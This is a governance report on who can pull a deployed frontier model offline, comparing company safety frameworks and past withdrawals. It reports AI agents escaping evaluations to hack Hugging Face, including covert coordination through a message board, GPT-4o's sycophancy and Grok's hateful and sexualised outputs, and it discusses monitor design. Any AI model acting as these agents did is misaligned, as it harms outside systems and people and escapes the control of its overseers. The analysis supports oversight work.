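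The trustees could do more before an emergency than during one. They already advise the board, and they elected both members of its safety and risk committee. They could ask those directors to have the board adopt a rule on who may withdraw a live model, who takes over if that person can't be reached, and how soon the committee must hear about it.

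## Who holds this authority at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon?

At all five companies, management appears to decide whether to release a model, and no published rule lets anyone outside management overrule it. None of them describes anything like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Only xAI's rules mention shutting down a system already in use, and they do not identify who would give the order.

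Each company has published a framework for severe risks. The frameworks differ mainly in how precisely they identify the person who approves a launch.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April, is the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff test how close it comes to certain dangerous capabilities. If the model has reached one, Google releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

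The framework does not explain what that function is. Its governance section is one short paragraph. In it, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not list any. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, called the section thin.

An earlier version, 2.0, was more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, it gave three councils as examples of bodies that could approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability. The AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council belonged to the lab, and the Trust & Compliance Council belonged to Google. The text joined them with "and/or", so it was unclear whether the lab's councils could approve a plan without Google's. The councils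 may still approve these plans, but version 3.1 mentions none of them.

Google and Google DeepMind also share responsibility in other ways. Google's vice president for trust and safety and Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility jointly introduced the company's annual report on responsible AI in February 2026 (Richardson and King, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*).

Withdrawing a Gemini model would involve even more of the company. The team that builds the Gemini app moved into Google DeepMind in October 2024, but Google Search and Google Cloud also use Gemini models and have their own managers. The framework treats Google as a single organisation, so a release counts as internal if it goes only to Google employees. It does not address whether the lab can remove a model from a product that another division runs.

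Google applies its risk process "both before and after deployment". If an incident reveals something new about a live model, staff may update its safeguards, risk assessment or safety case (the written argument that severe risks are under control). The governance function reviews material changes to a safety case. The only outcome mentioned in the framework is a further update to the assessment or the safety case. The governance function can accept a risk and presumably can also reject it, so a withdrawal is possible, but Google has not committed to one. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer thought Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

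Google may also conclude that its own model adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections. That would be an argument for leaving a live model in service, because attackers could use the other company's model instead. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework does not require a board or trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on this argument.

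### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, is clearer about who approves a launch. Staff rate a model's risk for each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and add safeguards until every rating is low or medium. The test results and a recommendation then go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. They make the final decision or delegate it, and must check that the recommendation is a good-faith attempt to assess the model.

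Microsoft does not list these officers or their delegates. The only executive it identifies by title is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the company's practices before it adopts them. Natasha Crampton held that post when Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

Microsoft makes the firmest promise of the five about risks it cannot control. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. It reassesses models covered by its framework at least every six months, so it could find such a risk in a live model, and pausing deployment would then most naturally mean taking the model offline. However, the promise appears in a passage about checking a model after adding safeguards, which usually happens before release, and Microsoft does not assign the decision to anyone. The framework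 mentions response policies for serious incidents but does not describe them.

The framework covers models that Microsoft builds. It covers other developers' models only if Microsoft has retrained them using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Many of the models that Microsoft hosts for customers therefore fall outside the framework, but under its hosting terms Microsoft can still retire them with shorter notice than usual over a security problem.

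Microsoft's board and internal auditors oversee the framework, but the company does not say that either can reverse the executives' decision. The framework also does not include a successor to the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft once ran jointly with OpenAI.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, under which its models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The Next Web reported that in October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop such a model mid-task.

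Neither statement establishes who may withdraw a model from service. The draft code concerns how a model behaves when someone tries to stop it, and Microsoft had not yet used the code in training. Nadella's principle would let a customer stop an AI agent that was deleting the wrong files, but the underlying model would remain available for every other task.

### Meta

Meta identifies its decision-makers most clearly. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), gives the main roles to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Together they assign each model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with specialists from other fields when needed. The two executives can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

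The framework is inconsistent about whether the director can approve a model alone. One passage gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer "or" the director, but another requires approval from the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director. On the stricter reading, the director could delay a launch by asking for more tests but could not approve one.

Meta's main commitment on live models is to promptly update its published report on a model if circumstances materially change the risk assessment, for example after a major incident. It may also re-evaluate safeguards periodically, and it has a global incident response programme, which the framework describes in two sentences. None of these measures commits Meta to restricting or withdrawing a model, and the two executives' authority over live models has to be inferred.

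It is strange that Meta's framework does not establish who could order a shutdown, because Meta treats the ability to shut down an AI system as one of the main protections against catastrophe. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down such a system. Meta also plans to publish the behaviour it intends for each frontier model, including "acquiescence to shutdown", so it has considered whether a model would obey an order to stop.

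Meta still allows open releases, in which it publishes a model's weights. After the Chief AI Officer decides to release a model this way, no one at Meta can pause or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

Meta's board "provides oversight" of product and regulatory compliance. As at Microsoft, the framework gives it no specific power to stop a launch or withdraw a model.

### xAI

xAI makes the Grok models. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) addresses withdrawal directly. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. It can also cut off the accounts of people misusing the system.

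The December 2025 version mentioned a shutdown only as a way to prevent a "catastrophic event" (xAI, 2025). The newer wording covers lesser harms, so it would fit the Saturday attack on hospitals, but a shutdown is still only an option. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI makes a stronger commitment to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if its systemic risks are acceptable. "Use" could include continued use, which would require xAI to stop offering a live model whose risks had become unacceptable.

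The framework doesn't assign a decision-maker to either provision or to launches. xAI designates "risk owners", who work to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, partly by monitoring public comments on the social network X. It does not publish their names or positions. In the hospital example, a risk owner might be the first person at xAI to notice the attack, but the framework doesn't establish whether that person could shut Grok down or would have to persuade somebody else. The December version also made risk owners responsible for periodically auditing how the company applied its rules, but xAI dropped that duty in the June version.

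SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute. The purchase put SpaceX's board above xAI's management. The June framework is in the name of xAI LLC, and a limited liability company does not need its own board. The change in leadership may be small in practice, because Musk already led both companies.

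xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a PBC, in 2023 but gave up that status in May 2024, so the later purchase did not end any legal duty to balance profit against the public good.

SpaceX's decision to go public probably increased outside scrutiny more than its purchase of xAI did. Its May 2026 filing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, as Swift (2026) reported in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. AI safety groups had already signed a letter raising concerns about the combined company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser and one of the people behind the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers. Investors who read such warnings can press SpaceX to explain who controls Grok, but they can't order the company to withdraw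 it.

### Amazon

Amazon develops the Nova models and hosts other companies' models on Bedrock. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework covers only models Amazon develops, so it would not apply to Claude, which Amazon cut off at Anthropic's request in June 2026.

If tests show that an Amazon model has crossed a danger threshold, the testing team reports the results to the senior vice president responsible for building it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then reviews the planned safeguards and takes part in the "go/no-go decision". Amazon's framework does not define that term. If it means the same people, the executive whose team built the model helps decide whether it is safe enough to launch. The security chief and the lawyers have less to gain from the launch, but Amazon does not say whether either could block it.

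Amazon has promised to re-evaluate a live model before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable, and it repeated this promise in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It also has procedures for quickly fixing safety incidents, including ways users have found around a model's safeguards. Amazon's own framework includes no further step if a fix does not work.

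Amazon takes models out of service on a commercial timetable. eWEEK reported in *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) that several Nova models were approaching end-of-life deadlines in July 2026 as Amazon moved resources to a new frontier model.

### The five frameworks side by side

"Not stated" in this table means the company's published framework does not cover the point. The company may still have internal instructions on it. Google and xAI have restricted live products without a published rule on who decides.

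| Company | Who takes the release decision | Who advises | What covers a model already in service | Whether a board or outside body can overrule management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unidentified "governance function" | Internal and outside experts, as needed | Updated assessments and safeguards; withdrawal not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Authors of the recommendation not stated | Six-monthly reassessment, incident response and a pause if Microsoft cannot control a risk; who orders it not stated | Board oversight and internal audit; power to overrule not stated |
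| Meta | Chief AI Officer, perhaps also the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams, other specialists as needed | Updated report after a major incident, incident response; withdrawal not stated | Board oversight; power to overrule not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Optional temporary shutdown; who orders it not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | The testing team; the roles of the security chief and lawyers not stated | Re-evaluation before major updates, incident response; withdrawal not stated | Not stated |

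Directors can ordinarily overrule executives, so these boards still have power despite the gaps in the last column. But none of these documents contains a procedure for employees to take a concern about a live model to the board, or a rule on when management must consult the board.

### How independent reviewers graded them

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey, which xAI did not return. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 out of 4.3, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

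Google DeepMind received a C− for governance and accountability, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades are a poor guide to who can stop a model, because three of the four indicators used concern whistleblowing. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant because they partly reflect who makes decisions and who oversees them. Google DeepMind received a C for its framework, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

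The reviewers found it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind, and the institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. The reviewers criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions, and found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body.

The index's reviewers assessed xAI on its August 2025 framework. xAI had replaced that framework once before the index's evidence cutoff, and did so again four weeks after it. The June 2026 version partly addresses the reviewers' complaint that nothing connected the company's danger thresholds to its deployment decisions, but it does not resolve their complaint that the framework names no decision-maker.

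*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve developers, including Microsoft and Amazon. It analyses what their policies have in common, so it does not provide the missing grades. It also uses 2025 versions of several policies that the companies have since replaced.

### When one shareholder controls the company

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board, and he controls most of its shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He could withdraw a model with a single instruction, and no investor could reverse the decision.

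Meta's board can order a model offline by majority vote even if Zuckerberg objects, but he has enough votes to replace the directors. In a Delaware company, a majority shareholder can usually do this in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter prevents it. Replacing directors might take Anthropic's trustees weeks.

Directors who expect to lose a fight with Zuckerberg may never start one. They might persuade him in private instead, which could work well, but outsiders would not be able to tell whether the board had any influence. Other shareholders could sue if they thought Zuckerberg had abused his control, but a lawsuit would come too late to take a dangerous model offline.

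Musk has similar control over SpaceX, and therefore over xAI. Control is less concentrated at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them, but neither is chief executive. If a Google executive refused to withdraw Gemini, the founders could intervene if they agreed to, because they could replace the board that the executive answers to. However, Google's framework doesn't require anyone to tell them about a problem.

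Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder with a majority of the votes, so their boards can more freely overrule a chief executive without losing their seats. But large investors have more influence over these boards than over Meta's, and those investors may dislike an expensive withdrawal of a model.

### A model inside a much larger business

A large company with other sources of income can better afford to take a model offline. Anthropic sells little besides Claude, while Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising and Amazon from shopping and cloud computing. Withdrawing every Nova model for a month might have little effect on Amazon's shareholders.

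The advantage shrinks when the group builds a model into its other products. Withdrawing a Gemini model could affect search, email and thousands of business customers, and each of those products has a manager with reasons to object. Such a company would probably try a restriction or a rollback first. That is often sensible, but negotiating with the managers could take up the hours when a withdrawal would help most.

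Company size also affects what directors hear about. Amazon's board oversees warehouses, data centres and a film studio, and SpaceX's oversees rockets and satellites. None of the five frameworks mentions a board committee dedicated to AI safety. An existing committee may cover AI safety alongside audits or public policy, but its members would depend on management to decide which incidents were serious enough to report. Directors could set up a dedicated committee at a single meeting, but at Meta or SpaceX the committee would last only as long as the controlling shareholder allowed.

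Delaware's courts have given directors one reason to oversee the safety of AI models. In 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee safety, partly because no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. Alphabet and Amazon are also Delaware companies, and their directors could face a similar claim if a model caused a disaster and nobody on the board had been responsible for asking about its safety. That claim would be harder to win, because safe aircraft are central to Boeing's business and a single AI model may not be central to Alphabet's or Amazon's.

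## How does a warning reach someone who can stop a model?

A chief executive or director can order a model offline only after learning that something is wrong with it. A junior employee, a customer or an automated monitor may detect the problem first. Somebody then has to recognise that it is serious and tell someone with authority. This took about eight weeks at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's incident plan

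OpenAI has not published its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but summarises it in about a page of the Frontier Governance Framework.

At OpenAI, a warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or the company's review of activity on and off its services. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The response teams then take over. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and checks whether the law requires it to report the incident. It also reviews what happened and records the lessons "if needed".

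The severity rating is probably the most important step, because it presumably determines who gets a phone call. In the Saturday hospital attack example, the engineer on duty discovered the attack directly. If the first sign had instead been a support ticket from one hospital's IT department, the employee reading it would have known of only one break-in and might reasonably have rated it as minor misuse that could wait until Monday. Nobody with authority over the model would have heard about the attack until someone connected several such tickets.

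OpenAI has not published its severity levels, the deadline for each, whom staff must notify, or who may order containment. Some secrecy makes sense, since attackers who knew the thresholds could try to stay below them. Knowing which executive can order a withdrawal seems less useful to them.

The company has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, so staff may have to decide which plan applies. This is difficult when the intruder is one of the company's own models.

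### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of their hacking ability. The model most responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, also took part, but the copies in the evaluations ran with reduced safeguards.

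The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response |
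| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and made repairs over two days |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff resumed the evaluations |
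| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to an evaluation | Staff investigated and began stopping evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May, and a separate group of responders had noticed it on 27 June. But OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident on 5 July. They had the damaged service repaired, which seemed to solve the problem, but agents were back on the internet the day after the evaluations resumed.

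OpenAI has not explained the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that the evaluation asked models to find and exploit security flaws, so suspicious activity could easily look like part of the test. OpenAI also concluded that this kind of behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Its security team dealt with the compromised service in July. Alignment researchers might have seen sooner why it mattered that agents working on separate tasks were cooperating.

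The company's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. It says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account that they "should have".

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. An internal alarm started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI. Staff confirmed the connection to the Hugging Face attack the next day by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face.

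Other companies besides OpenAI have missed similar incidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting.

### When executives already know

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no additional controls followed.

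In this case, people with the authority to act had the information and decided to continue, so passing on warnings faster would not have helped. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. If so, a security warning could reach Brockman or Stuckey without ever reaching Altman. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns.

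OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversaw the company's review of the incident and received regular briefings on the new restrictions in the company's research systems. OpenAI planned to discuss the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

What the committee knew before the incident is not public. *Not For Private Gain* argues that in the restructuring the nonprofit kept control over decisions such as how quickly to resume testing. On that view, the committee could have objected to the 7 July restart if it had known. But part-time directors are unlikely to have heard about a restart that staff regarded as routine.

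The independent investigation didn't settle these questions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins with the restart and ends before OpenAI discovered its role. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of how staff handled the earlier alarms.

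California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If there were more than 80, staff had many chances to learn what a serious incident looked like, though frequent incidents can make each new one seem ordinary. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

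### From the alarm to a complete stop

OpenAI blocked the evaluation the same day it understood what had happened. Stopping the research model everywhere took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. To stop a model, a company has to know everywhere it is running, and OpenAI did not know this at first, even for a model that had never left its research systems.

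This is indirect evidence about deployed models. OpenAI's products have safeguards that these evaluations lacked, including a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later ran this safeguard on records of the incident, and the reviewing model flagged many of the dangerous actions. A deployed product also has users who may complain when it misbehaves, while few people were watching the evaluations.

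But stopping an evaluation is much easier than withdrawing a live model, because it only loses some research time and doesn't cut off any customers. Even so, staff thought stopping was unnecessary on 27 June. They would probably be more reluctant to interrupt a model that millions of people were using, unless the danger to the public was obvious.

GPT-5.6 Sol apparently stayed in service throughout, since OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. There was a reasonable case for keeping it online. In a test created after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That result came too late to inform any decision in the first hours to leave the model online. OpenAI has not said whether anyone formally considered restricting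 it.

### How staff can report a concern

An employee whose manager dismisses a warning needs another way to raise it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) handles reports that the company has breached its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A separate policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation, dated March 2026, covers these reports. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had already promised that staff could report anonymously, that it would protect them from retaliation, and that reports about the RSO's conduct could go to members of the board. The last promise matters because the RSO is one of the people who decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

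These reports concern breaches of the policy, which makes them less useful for getting a live model withdrawn. Anthropic dropped its pledge to withdraw inadequately protected models in February 2026, so an employee who objected to leaving such a model in service might have no breach to report. They could still argue for a withdrawal without filing a report, but the protection against retaliation would be less certain to apply.

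Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected breach of the framework or to question how the company is carrying it out. The second ground could cover a decision to keep a dangerous model online, even if the decision broke no rule. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports appropriately, but it does not promise to pause anything in the meantime.

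California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with directors at least quarterly. A quarterly report would arrive too late for the Saturday attack on hospitals, but it could help with a problem that builds up over months, as OpenAI's did, if somebody reports it.

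### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety and alignment staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

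Their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and the posts they published with it, gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members, and according to the letter he understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this work.

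All three denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the resulting article had undermined their own work.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its information policies. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR. It called the matter a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that it had punished the three for speaking out or retreated from its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

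Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. A company investigating a serious security incident has good reason to control what its staff share, and it may have evidence it can't publish without exposing more confidential information. The former employees have given specific explanations, but they are defending their own conduct.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage warnings. Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies were still developing during the investigation and that they had followed the norms of the time. If staff don't know which conversations with outside experts are permitted, the safest choice is to have fewer of them. SB 53 may not help much, because it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. Without reversing the dismissals, OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing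 clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, as the letter asked.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. But METR was among the outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November, so that has not happened.

### Alerts within 30 minutes

Since the incident, OpenAI has tried to speed up warnings within its research division. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a new monitoring system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes, after which staff have up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. Those paged about the most severe alerts can also end the experiment themselves.

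A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the July break-in, and staff looked into it, so speed alone would not have prevented the break-in. The new rule for cases of doubt might have made more difference, because on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it, as was apparently the case in June. In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

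The company also promised to revise its incident plan to define which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond, and to clarify "decision rights", including who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests those rights were unclear in July. Clarifying who can approve a restart could be especially useful, because the agents reached Hugging Face only after staff had stopped and restarted the evaluations.

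There is little evidence on whether OpenAI meets its 30-minute target. The company described it as a goal, and neither of its August accounts gives actual alert times. OpenAI did report that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop the evaluation. But OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, so they might do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

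The targets also apply to research. OpenAI's governance framework sets no deadline for alerting staff to a problem with a model in public use, or for deciding what to do about it.

Much of the new monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak and colleagues warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor and urged companies not to go ahead with changes that would make this worse. The 30-minute target applies only once the system detects something, so a company could meet it for every alert and still miss the most serious problem.

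## How fast have companies withdrawn or restricted live models, and who gave the order?

None of the seven companies' frameworks sets a deadline for taking a live model offline, so past cases are the best evidence of how fast it can happen. In the best-documented cases, companies acted between 16 hours and about three weeks after launch. No company has identified the person who gave the order.

These cases do not include OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News reported, or Anthropic's pause in general releases, because neither affected a live model.

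### Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images of people

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, as Snopes (2016) explained, and users soon got it to post racist remarks. Microsoft noticed "a coordinated effort by some users" within the first 24 hours and took the bot offline, according to a statement in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. Tay had been live for about 16 hours.

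Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (BBC's *Tay*). In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it would bring the bot back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users. But on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it and had to take it down again.

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022. Scientists quickly showed that it produced convincing nonsense, including references to papers that did not exist. Meta took the demo down two days later. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced this on Twitter and complained about people misusing the model. Meta left the weights available to researchers, so anyone with suitable machines could still run Galactica.

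Google restricted one function of its chatbot and left the rest running. It had added image generation to the chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users began sharing Gemini images that showed German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various ethnicities. Google paused the generation of images of people within days, on 22 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the function within weeks, but Google began to do so only in late August, starting with paying customers. A company can keep such a narrow restriction in place for six months because most users hardly notice it.

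### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

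OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. This one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

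Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, though some were worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

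The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few experienced people. It launched the update, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI's review rules had made that choice more likely. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Testers could give advice, but no rule required a delay to investigate their concerns. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user tests look good.

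The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored the update over the weekend, while users complained publicly that ChatGPT was supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas", as VentureBeat (2025) put it. OpenAI says the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which removed much of the harm.

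On Monday OpenAI began replacing the update with the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

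The bad version was therefore fully deployed for about four days. Roughly half of that time passed before OpenAI was sure something was wrong, and the rollback took most of the rest. Another 24 hours would be a long time in the example of the Saturday attack on hospitals. Switching a model off is probably faster than rolling it back, since the company doesn't have to move hundreds of millions of people to another version without interrupting them.

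### Grok in July 2025 and January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users' posts. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software behind that account and accidentally reintroduced some old instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. By the next day it was praising Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

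xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. It disabled the account's replies 16 hours after the update, or at about 3 pm Pacific time. If "morning" means 8 am, xAI left the bot posting for about seven hours after it first saw the problem. Early that evening, it thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify faults quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). The account was replying again within days. The episode did not delay xAI's next release, and the company launched Grok 4 the day after it had disabled the bot.

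The company acted much more slowly six months later. Users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

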